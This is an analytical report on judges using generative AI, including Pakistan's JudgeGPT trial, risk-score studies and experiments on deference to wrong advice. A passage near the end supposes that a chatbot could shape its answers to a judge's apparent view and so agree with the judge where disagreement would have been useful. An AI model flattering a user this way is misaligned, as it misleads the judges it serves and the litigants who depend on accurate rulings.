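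Another judge hoped AI would reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is". That is no longer true if the judge reveals an opinion in the question, for example by writing "He looks like a flight risk to me".

Five of the 12 judges sit on the country's highest court and only one sits on a county court, so the group is weak evidence about the busiest courts. Supreme Court justices usually write their own judgments and have less use for a drafting tool than a judge with a long list of small claims.

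### Deciding first, drafting afterwards

Rodriguez told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case and only in areas of law he knows well. This is a safeguard because a judge who has already chosen the legal test will notice if the draft applies a different one, and can compare the draft's conclusion with his own.

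But he uses AI well before the decision. He usually begins preparing for a hearing by having a tool build a timeline and set out the parties' claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory.

If the tool overlooks a remark on page 900 of the testimony, the mistake does no harm as long as Rodriguez has read the testimony himself and uses the tool as what he calls "an extra set of eyes". But if he reads only the passages it finds, he will decide without the remark, and the draft will omit it too. Deciding before drafting can't help with evidence he never saw. He says he does his own preparation, but the interview doesn't make clear how much of the file he reads when the tool has already searched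 it. Asking the tool for weaknesses on the plaintiff's side could also bias him, unless he asks the same about the defence.

Two state judges, Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida, likewise told Wu that AI helps them draft but does not decide. Patterson said he adds facts and case law to the AI's draft, which saves time compared with "starting from scratch". A judge who works this way also starts with the AI's structure and has to notice what is missing from it.

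### The errors judges cannot report

These accounts can mislead even if none of the judges are exaggerating, because judges can report only the errors they noticed. Two judges might each catch five wrong answers in a year. If the first judge's chatbot gave five wrong answers and the second's gave fifty, the first judge caught all of them and the second caught a tenth. Both would honestly say that checking works, and interviewing more judges would not reveal the difference.

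In Brazil, 48.9% of the judges who had used generative AI said they lacked confidence in its results. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) takes this as a sign that courts are avoiding automation bias, but a judge who distrusts a tool in general can still accept its output when busy.

According to one comment in the US survey, a law clerk wrote a memo for her judge and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. This came closer to a measurement because she had already done the work herself and could compare the two memos. The judge did not know which tool she had used, so the result can't be applied to any particular model, but a court could repeat the exercise with the tools its judges use. Patterson's court is already trying AI on old cases as well as active ones. He calls the preliminary results "very positive"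 but gives no figures.

One of the British judges proposed a randomised trial in which half the judges would have AI assistance and researchers would count how often each group's decisions were appealed. Another thought it would take "500 years to generate enough data". Appeals would also be a poor measure, because they can fail to reveal a skewed summary. Logging what judges do, as researchers did in a trial in Pakistan, avoids relying on the judges' memory or candour. Researchers would also have to know which of the AI's answers were wrong before they could learn how many errors judges miss.

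## The randomised trial of an AI assistant with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) went further than any survey by recording what judges typed into an AI assistant. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, for Pakistan's trial courts and offered it to more than 1,300 judges. The courts badly needed help because Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and in 2024 its trial courts held about 82% of the country's 2.26 million pending cases.

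### The three groups and the tool

The researchers enrolled 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, through the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. They randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | When they trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | Three waves, March 2024 to April 2025 |
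| Generic course with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February to April 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February to April 2025 |

Comparing the first two groups shows what the targeted training adds, and comparing the last two shows what access adds. The first group is so large because demand was high and the academy asked for more judges to get the full package.

JudgeGPT is a legal AI tool with the interface of an ordinary chatbot. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches 128,292 court rulings from 1900 to 2024 and 943 statutes, which the researchers split into passages of about 1,000 tokens. When a judge types a question, the software chooses search terms, ranks the passages by how well their words match those terms, and sends the top ten to the model with the question. The model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read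 the sources. The model has a hidden instruction to cite only the cases it receives.

This should reduce the number of invented cases, but nobody outside the project can tell by how much. When Ash and Mehmood registered the trial, they described the system and its training as "protected against plagiarism, hallucination, and providing false citations". Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, points out that they have not reported how often it hallucinates. JudgeGPT could also still cite overruled cases, because matching words can't show whether a case has been overruled.

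The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. Their teacher, Ash, showed them good and bad answers and told them to check the tool's output against the sources. The control group took a generic course with the same number of lectures, which covered legal research, machine learning and AI's limits and biases. These judges therefore also heard about the risks, but did not practise checking JudgeGPT's answers.

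### Who used it

Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access, and judges with the generic course sent about 25 more. Part of the gap between the two trained groups arose because most judges with targeted training had the tool for longer, so it is fairer to count from the week each judge got access. By week 40 of access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average and those with the generic course fewer than 50.

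The number of monthly JudgeGPT users peaked at 692 in March 2025, while the last courses were running, and fell to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. The records don't show whether those who stopped using it gave up on AI or switched to a different product.

In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. They had no JudgeGPT accounts, so they were presumably using chatbots such as ChatGPT, which, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, Pakistan's lower courts also use informally. Detection software classified about 15% of the text in the control group's rulings as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who often used some other AI. It did not record any conversations with those other tools, although those conversations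 are the most similar to Padilla's in Colombia or Munir's in Phalia.

Targeted training raised the share of frequent users by about 13 percentage points, but this comparison may not be fully random. According to a design document, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers randomly chose 487 to get the tool at once and scheduled the other 492 for September. These numbers exactly match the first two waves of the targeted group, so the early volunteers apparently had no chance of being assigned to either of the generic-course groups. They may have been keener on AI than the other judges. When Mehmood and colleagues count only the 218 targeted judges who trained in the same months as the control group, the increase is about 8 points and could easily be due to chance.

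### Cases resolved

The trial's best-known result is a 6.3% rise in resolved cases. Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district and year, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts. They tested whether districts where a larger share of judges had received targeted training in March 2024 had a larger increase in resolved cases in 2024, compared with 2021 to 2023.

The researchers estimate that going from no trained judges to all trained judges would lead a district to resolve 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges were trained, which implies roughly 1,848 extra cases (0.20 × 9,239), a 6.3% increase on the average district's 29,200 or so a year. David Autor, an economist at MIT, finds the figure credible, according to Telkom University. But it is much less certain than a trial with 1,559 randomly assigned judges would suggest.

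The researchers randomised judges, not districts, so a district's share of trained judges depends partly on the draw and partly on how many of its judges volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may also have been modernising in other ways. Districts with high and low shares looked similar before the trial, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a change that began in 2024. It would have been more convincing to compare districts that had equal numbers of volunteers but different numbers selected for training by the draw.

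The result also rests on a single year after the training, 2024, because the official figures for 2025 were not yet out. That year was unusual. Courts across the country closed nearly 5.0 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023, and no one attributes that 50% increase to the few hundred judges who had a chatbot. The researchers' method subtracts the average increase per district, but a big city court that grew by 50% would still show an above-average increase because it started with more cases. The 492 judges in the second wave also got JudgeGPT in September 2024. Districts with many first-wave judges probably had many second-wave judges too, so the estimated effect of the first wave may include work done by the second.

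There may also be an error in the data. A share of judges can't exceed 1, but in the paper's summary statistics this share has a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, which looks more like a headcount. The precision of the main estimate suggests that this is more than a misprint in one table. If the share had a standard deviation of 0.20, as the paper's text states, the textbook formula would give a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of roughly 9,000 cases, about as large as the estimate. With the standard deviation in the summary statistics, 4.9, it would be roughly 400. The reported standard error is 600, so this rough calculation suggests that the analysis used the impossible values. If those values belong to large courts, the 6.3% could partly reflect the national surge in closures.

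Some of the researchers' other checks support their result. The estimate stays positive when they leave out any one region and when they use the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share, though with all their controls the logarithm version is only weakly significant. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the size of the effect is doubtful until the researchers explain the odd values.

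The implied gain per judge is another reason for doubt. Mehmood and colleagues divide 9,239 by an average of 20 judges per district and get about 462 extra cases per trained judge per year, or 33% more than before. Yet trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have produced about two extra resolved cases. A judge who reuses one good template from JudgeGPT in dozens of routine orders might manage that, but it is hard to believe as an average. The widely quoted saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same 33%. It also assumes that courts would employ fewer judges, which nobody observed, and leaves out the labour cost of building and maintaining the tool.

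### Appeals and the quality of rulings

Losing parties did not appeal more often, as they might have if trained judges had become careless. The rate was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and at median exposure it fell by less than 0.2, a change too small and uncertain to mean much. This rate covers only appeals to other judges within the district courts. The researchers do not yet have data on appeals to the High Courts or on how often higher courts reverse the rulings, and they expect these may take several years. Even then, most errors would never come before a second judge, because only about 2% of cases are appealed at this first level.

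The researchers measured quality more directly using rulings that judges had submitted through the courses, some from before the training and some from after. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, compared pairs of rulings by the same judge without being told which came first. It rated the later one better in about 59% of pairs from the targeted group and 42% from the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers then rated 90 pairs in the same way. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

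The lawyers' check makes it likely that GPT-5-mini's scores reflected real features of the rulings. But the lawyers and the model saw only the rulings, not the case files. A ruling that leaves out a witness who complicates the case may read better than one that discusses the witness at length, and neither the lawyers nor the model could have detected the omission. Judge Neals's withdrawn ruling might also have scored well on clarity and reasoning.

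The difference between the groups is also fragile. It comes from 259 judges, is only marginally significant, and can't be distinguished from chance in a more cautious test that Mehmood and colleagues also report. Nearly half of the 17-point gap comes from the control group falling below 50%, to 42%. That result is strange, because it means GPT-5-mini tended to rate those judges' earlier rulings above their later ones, and a general course on technology is unlikely to make anyone write worse. Perhaps judges submitted different kinds of ruling the second time, in which case the same could have happened in the targeted group.

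The length and readability of written rulings hardly changed, and a separate analysis found no clear change in bias about gender or religion. The trial found no sign that JudgeGPT made written rulings worse, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline in their accuracy. The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without targeted training may reduce quality, but the results don't support this, because the estimate for that group is positive and very imprecise.

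### What judges asked for

A language model sorted the prompts in the trial's chat logs by task and by what the judge seemed to want. The table gives the average across 805 judges, with examples adapted from real prompts.

| Task | Share of a judge's conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a general legal question | 39.7% | Must the plaintiff appear in person when filing a family suit? |
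| Improving existing text | 16.7% | Fix the grammar in this judgment |
| Writing new text | 15.2% | Rewrite an order to follow a particular precedent |
| Finding statutes and cases | 11.8% | Find judgments where the location of a property was in dispute |
| Asking what to decide | 7.8% | Which of two brothers should win a dispute over the family business? |
| Summarising or questioning a document | 4.2% | Summarise this High Court order |
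| Other, including translation | 4.6% | How can I become chief justice? |

In nearly 60% of prompts, judges sought information. In about a fifth, they told JudgeGPT to carry out something they had already decided, such as drafting an order with a given result. In another fifth, they handed over substantive work, asking JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little guidance. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail when the investigating officer had added his name to the case.

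In published rulings, every judge who disclosed asking a chatbot about the outcome of a case claimed to have decided first. In the Pakistani logs, however, judges routinely asked what to decide, though they knew that the researchers kept records and had heard in the course that the decision was theirs. JudgeGPT had handled about 135,000 conversations by May 2026, so these requests probably number in the thousands. Some may have come from judges who had already made up their minds and wanted a second opinion.

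The boundaries between the categories are blurry, and the researchers report no human check of the sorting. The model that sorted the prompts received only the prompts, without JudgeGPT's answers. When a judge wrote "acquit and draft the order", that input didn't show whether the judge had reached the result alone or taken it from an earlier conversation. Requests for information can matter as much as requests for a decision. One of the researchers' examples of seeking information is a judge asking for precedents for dismissing an injunction application, and a judge who reads only the answer to that request sees one side of the law.

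Compared with judges who took the generic course, those with targeted training used JudgeGPT more to improve and summarise text and less for general legal questions, which the course had described as risky. They also told it more often to carry out decisions they had already made. According to Telkom University, training also reduced the proportion of prompts that delegated too much.

Training judges to use AI more sensibly may lead them to delegate more decisions in total, even if it lowers the share of their prompts that do so, because trained judges used the tool much more. Suppose targeted training cut that share from 30% to 15%. By week 40, a judge with the generic course would have delegated decisions in about 15 of 50 prompts, and a judge with targeted training in about 30 of 200.

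The shift towards summarising lowers the risk of invented law, because the judge supplies the document. But any summary can leave something out, and omissions are harder to spot than invented law.

### Whether judges caught the errors

The trial measured none of the four numbers a court needs in order to tell whether human review works, such as the share of the AI's errors that judges catch. It was designed to test whether AI makes courts more productive, so the researchers had no particular need to plant errors.

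The trial's results are therefore compatible with either good or poor oversight. Suppose JudgeGPT answered one question in ten wrongly. Judges could have resolved more cases, written slightly better-looking rulings and faced a stable appeal rate whether they corrected all of those answers or missed most of them. If they missed most, the appeal rate could still have been stable provided that few of the losing parties noticed the errors or could afford to appeal.

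The productivity result raises the worry that judges may have done less checking. Trained judges reported no change in their weekly hours of legal research or administrative work. If they resolved 33% more cases in the same total time, they spent about a quarter less time on each case. They might have saved that time on typing and searching, which would do no harm, or on reading. In the article that Telkom University reposted, one participating judge, whose caseload has not dropped below 1,000 in over a decade, said that when faced with ten pages of a precedent, "now I ask JudgeGPT to just summarize it for me". This judge was using the tool to avoid reading the precedent, even though the footnotes in JudgeGPT's answers let judges open the source.

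The researchers don't report how often judges opened those footnotes. Opening a footnote doesn't prove that a judge read the source carefully, but a judge who never opened one was not checking citations inside the tool. A count of footnotes opened would also have shown whether the lessons on verification worked, which the rest of the data can't establish. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the references JudgeGPT gives them, in a ruling that Courting the Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan* dates to April 2025. Justice Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the ruling, had advised the researchers on the tool.

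Researchers can measure accuracy when the right answers are known. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students reviewed requests for rulings against absent defendants, some with an AI assistant that quoted the case files and some without. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement, and their errors fell by up to 62% on the requirements that took the most searching. The students had more time than judges with a thousand cases, so the result may not apply to judges. Still, it supports the claim that a person and an AI tool together can decide more accurately. The Pakistani trial can't support that claim, although it had 23 times as many participants.

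It is also unclear how far the trial's results apply to other tools. Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum that his team built JudgeGPT because commercial chatbots often made up Pakistani cases. A judge using one without training or footnotes might do worse than the judges in the trial. But The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* calls the productivity gains a probable minimum, because reasoning models have since replaced GPT-4. Newer models would probably save more time, but whether they would also lead to fewer wrong rulings depends partly on whether judges keep checking a tool that is usually right.

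The researchers could easily have tested this in the courses, where more than 95% of the judges handed in at least one assignment. They could have put a few wrong answers from JudgeGPT into the exercises and counted how many judges noticed, without any risk to real litigants. Laboratory experiments on deference to AI advice use a similar method, though seldom with judges.

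## Whether people defer to wrong advice: experiments and the record of risk scores

Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong advice by giving them deliberately wrong advice on cases with known answers. They have done this mostly with members of the public. Much of the evidence on real judges comes from risk scores, which courts used in bail and sentencing long before chatbots existed. The results for both groups are mixed, but broadly, laboratory subjects seem to defer to machines and judges seem to ignore them.

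### Wrong advice in the laboratory

For their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 Spanish adults, only 12 of whom reported any work or study connected with justice. Each person read three criminal cases, about a homicide, threats and a trespass, with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case, but the researchers had fixed its ratings, which were right in the first two cases and the opposite of what the evidence supported in the third.

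Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. These are the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong:

| | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
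| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were initially far more accurate than those who saw the rating first. But after they saw it, at least 17 of the 49 who had been right no longer were, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups was then small enough to be due to chance.

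Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating. Another 67 also got the case wrong at that step, and since there were only three ratings to choose from, they must have picked "medium". Some may have been unsure, but the pattern looks more like anchoring than automation bias. The 67 rejected the AI's answer but still ended up closer to it, like the judge in the invented bail case who finds $50,000 absurd and settles on $20,000.

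This weakens the case for having judges decide before they consult a chatbot, because deciding first protected the initial judgment but not the final one. A judge who writes down a provisional view, reads the chatbot's answer and then reconsiders may lose most of the benefit.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases and estimated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI rating was wrong in three of the cases. The researchers had removed the ambiguous witness statements, so the right verdict was obvious. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, against 18.1 for those who had not. When it pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 with the wrong rating and 79.8 without it. The wrong advice moved judgments about ten points toward the wrong verdict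 in cases that people could easily have decided alone.

Correct advice helped in the first experiment but made no detectable difference in the second. In the second experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants ever accepted a wrong rating, but only about 30% got all three cases with wrong ratings right when they could see the rating, whichever order they had followed. Agudo and colleagues think participants would probably have accepted wrong ratings outright more often if the cases had been more ambiguous. Judges see many ambiguous cases, since parties have less reason to fight over obvious ones.

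In other experiments, people resisted advice more. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction and could then change their answer. They changed it in 7% of cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The researchers had told them the program was right 68% of the time, which may have made them more cautious. In fields outside law, people have followed bad advice more readily. Agudo and colleagues cite a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly advised against a drug.

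### Judges and lawyers as subjects

Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's study of 167 US federal magistrate judges, in which anchoring, framing and other biases affected the judges' decisions. A later study found that irrelevant numbers distorted the damages and sentences that judges chose. Experiments like these use written scenarios with nothing at stake, so they show that judges can be swayed but don't measure how often this happens in court.

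Some of the best evidence from real courts predates chatbots and involves no AI. Sentencing guidelines use a calculation to recommend a sentence, and the people who do the calculation sometimes make mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used those mistakes as a natural experiment. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) summarises their finding that recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low changed the sentences. This is close to an experiment in which judges are deliberately given wrong advice. The judges could have caught the errors by redoing the calculation, but at least some evidently did not.

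Judges also follow advice from people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ebbesen and Konečni (1975) found that bail judges said they weighed many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is typical, a judge who ignores a risk score may be deferring to someone else.

Experiments with language models have tested different questions. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students received the documents that open a lawsuit with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time they took by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, though it may draw attention away from whatever the software leaves unmarked. In the experiment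 on default judgments, law students with an AI assistant were more accurate on average, but such an average can hide a group of cases in which wrong advice made them less accurate.

A survey experiment, also called *Judging AI* but unrelated to Rodriguez's article, randomly gave judges one of three messages about AI. The message that AI enhances the judge's role raised their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. The effects were small, accounting for 2% to 6% of the differences between judges, and the experiment measured judges' attitudes but did not measure their decisions. Still, the results suggest that how a court introduces a tool can change how much judges trust it before they see any of its answers.

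### One judge in Wisconsin

Risk scores are usually much simpler than chatbots. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known American scores, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime and commit a violent crime. A fixed rule then turns the ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation was either a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return, or cash bail.

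*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the score that began there in 2017. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the score and recommendation if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from the lawyers. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond 74.8% of the time without the printout and 74.4% of the time with it, so the printout appears to have had no effect.

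A later analysis of slightly updated data, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), shows otherwise. It compared each decision with the recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw. The first two rows below follow from its case counts.

| The score recommended | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
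| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Either | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the changes cancelled out in the total. The overall rise of 5.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is 2.0 points.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time. But this judge's decisions also matched the score in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, so the rate of agreement alone can't show that the score influenced decisions. The same caution applies when a judge says that a chatbot usually confirms what he or she thinks.

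The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the score. Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble, so the judge was right to resist much of its advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a language model gave worse decisions, but their paper dates from October 2024 and doesn't cover current models.

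The trial covers many cases but only one judge, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They also argue that the trial's design may have affected how much that judge used the score. A person who sees a score in only half of all cases may ignore it in order to treat everyone alike, and might rely on it more if it appeared in every case. They support this with a mathematical model and simulations, not observations of judges, but it is a good reason not to treat the 5.6 points as a general figure.

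A second randomised trial, in Polk County, Iowa, found a clearer change. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the score led to more releases without money bail and more high cash bonds. Repeat offending did not change, and missed court dates may have increased.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's experience helps distinguish the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Its bail judges already knew whether a formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, a new state law began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in the months before, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of such cases.

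Albright finds that the law increased decisions without money bail by about 50% for these defendants. Part of the increase might have come from the law's other change, which required judges to consider the risk rating. They had apparently already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from their ratings.

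A 50% rise from 32% gives about 48%, so judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. The 50% figure measures the kind of bail judges set, not how many people were released, since some defendants pay money bail and go home.

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the offenders recommended for one, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

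Overall, judges sent the same share of nonviolent offenders to jail or prison as before, and the researchers found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version, keeps these conclusions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, which reports on over 50,000 Virginia convictions, sounds more favourable because it focuses on people the scores rated low risk. In drug cases, for instance, the recommendation made them 16% more likely to avoid incarceration. The two results are compatible because Stevenson and Doleac found that judges became harsher with high-risk offenders at the same time.

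Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this literature that risk scores have had at most modest effects. This is fair for outcomes such as crime and total incarceration, but less so for Kentucky's bail decisions. They also hold that judges do not over-rely on scores, but the evidence does not establish this, because most of these studies count overrides without showing whether judges overrode the recommendations that were wrong.

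### Following the advice that fits

*Selective adherence* means following advice that fits one's existing views and discounting advice that doesn't. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), summarised by Agudo and colleagues, participants were more willing to follow a risk score when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

In Virginia and Kentucky, judges' discretion similarly added a racial difference that the recommendations did not contain, at least among people with equal scores. Virginia judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. An earlier version of Albright's Kentucky study found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk.

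Selective adherence can be reasonable. Virginia's judges were also lenient with many young offenders who had high scores. The formula was probably right about their risk, since young people reoffend more, but courts have long been more lenient with the young because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration, relative to older offenders, by 15 percentage points. Because judges used their discretion, it rose by only 4 points.

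Whether an override improves a decision therefore depends on the reason for it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. These judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating details in the case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will cause trouble before trial.

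A study that measures only decisions can also miss selective adherence. Suppose a judge and an adviser each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 32 cases, and the adviser will be right in 16 of those. A judge who heeds the adviser only when they agree will ignore its advice in all 32 cases and still make 20 mistakes, so the advice appears to have had no effect. But in 4 of those 20 cases the adviser made the same mistake, leaving the judge more confident in the wrong answer and perhaps harder for the defence lawyer to persuade.

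A risk score at least stays the same whatever the judge thinks. If a chatbot adjusted its answer to the judge's apparent view, it would agree with the judge in some of the 16 cases where disagreement was useful.

### How large the clash really is

| Who received the advice | The advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Spanish adults (Agudo and colleagues) | A wrong rating of guilt | 17% accepted it, and 45% chose the middle rating |
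| Participants in Grgić-Hlača's experiment | A prediction with its accuracy stated | They changed 7% of their answers |
| One judge in Dane County | A score and a recommendation | Agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5% |
| Bail judges in Kentucky | A recommendation added to a known rating | Lenient bail rose by 30% to 40% in borderline cases |
| Sentencing judges in Virginia | A recommendation against jail or prison | Judges followed it less than half the time |

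Machine advice influenced some decisions by both laboratory subjects and judges, though most of the subjects did not simply accept it. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the risk score in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% after seeing it, a reduction of nearly a fifth. That is close to the 17% of people who accepted the wrong rating in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment. The two percentages measure different things, but they don't suggest that judges respond to such advice very differently from laboratory subjects.

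The laboratory experiments and the Wisconsin trial still conflict, mainly on accuracy. The laboratory subjects became much less accurate when the advice was wrong, while the Wisconsin judge's accuracy did not change. But the experimenters deliberately gave wrong advice and measured its effect only in those cases. The judge in the trial received both good and bad advice, so harm from the bad advice could have cancelled out benefits from the good. A study of real defendants can't easily separate these effects, because nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

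In one well-known case, though, professionals making real decisions agreed with a risk score far more often than volunteers did in an online experiment. Catalonia's prison system uses a score called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the people it rated high risk went on to reoffend. Some of that agreement may be genuine, since the officials also know the inmates. But an official needs a second person's approval to change a rating, whereas a bail judge in Wisconsin can ignore the score.

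### Bare numbers and fluent reasons

Judges may resist risk scores partly because a score gives them little information. A judge who has just heard from the defence lawyer may not see why a number between 1 and 6 should matter more than the lawyer's argument. A chatbot can give a conclusion, reasons for it and a reply to the judge's objection. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that such human-like answers lead judges and lawyers to trust AI too much. It offers no experiment, and its example from Turkey does not quite fit the argument. An enforcement office there preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents, so it over-relied on a number rather than on a human-like answer.

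Kentucky offers better evidence that the form of advice matters. Judges there changed their behaviour once the state attached a plain recommendation to the formula's prediction, although the prediction itself stayed the same. The recommendation included no reasoning about the individual defendant, so the result shows the effect of an officially backed instruction. Adding reasons might strengthen this effect, or might weaken it by giving the judge something to check. If a chatbot writes that a man missed three court dates, the judge can look in the file and find that he missed only one, whereas a label such as "high risk" gives the judge no specific fact to check.

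The confidence a model expresses may matter as much as the reasons it gives. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) proposes measuring how often a model gives a wrong legal verdict while rating its own certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10. This rate is useful because readers have little else to go on when an answer sounds sensible. Participants in Grgić-Hlača's experiment knew that the program was wrong about a third of the time and mostly kept their own answers. Judges seldom have a comparable error rate for the questions they put to a chatbot.

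### Judges and lay people

There is little evidence that judges' training explains their resistance. Agudo and colleagues used members of the public partly because Green and Chen (2021) had found that lay people and professionals behave alike with such systems. Catalonia's officials were also professionals. Judges were swayed by anchors in the scenario experiments, and mistaken guideline calculations changed real sentences.

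Bail judges have goals of their own, which experimental subjects usually lack. The participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments only had to decide whether the evidence pointed to guilt. Judges also think about mercy, jail crowding and what will happen to them if they are wrong. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but they cannot identify a detained defendant who would have behaved well.

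Albright thinks judges in Kentucky followed the legislature's recommendation of leniency because doing so let them share the blame for a bad outcome. In Virginia, the risk score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be because a low score protected lenient judges from criticism. *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024) describes research by Esthappan in which judges often deferred to scores when they thought a charge reflected poverty or addiction more than a danger to the public. A mistake in those cases posed little risk to the judges' reputations.

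If judges follow advice mainly to avoid blame, they should defer less to ChatGPT than to an official score. No legislature has endorsed its answers, and a judge who blamed it for a bad decision would look worse than one who had made the mistake alone. But a tool that the court supplies and encourages judges to use could offer the same protection as Kentucky's recommendation, and judges might follow it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

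### Advice the judge asked for

Judges receive risk scores whether or not they want them, but they choose when to consult a chatbot, and will often do so because the answer is not obvious. This could make a large difference to how often they defer to the advice, even if their attitude to machines stays the same.

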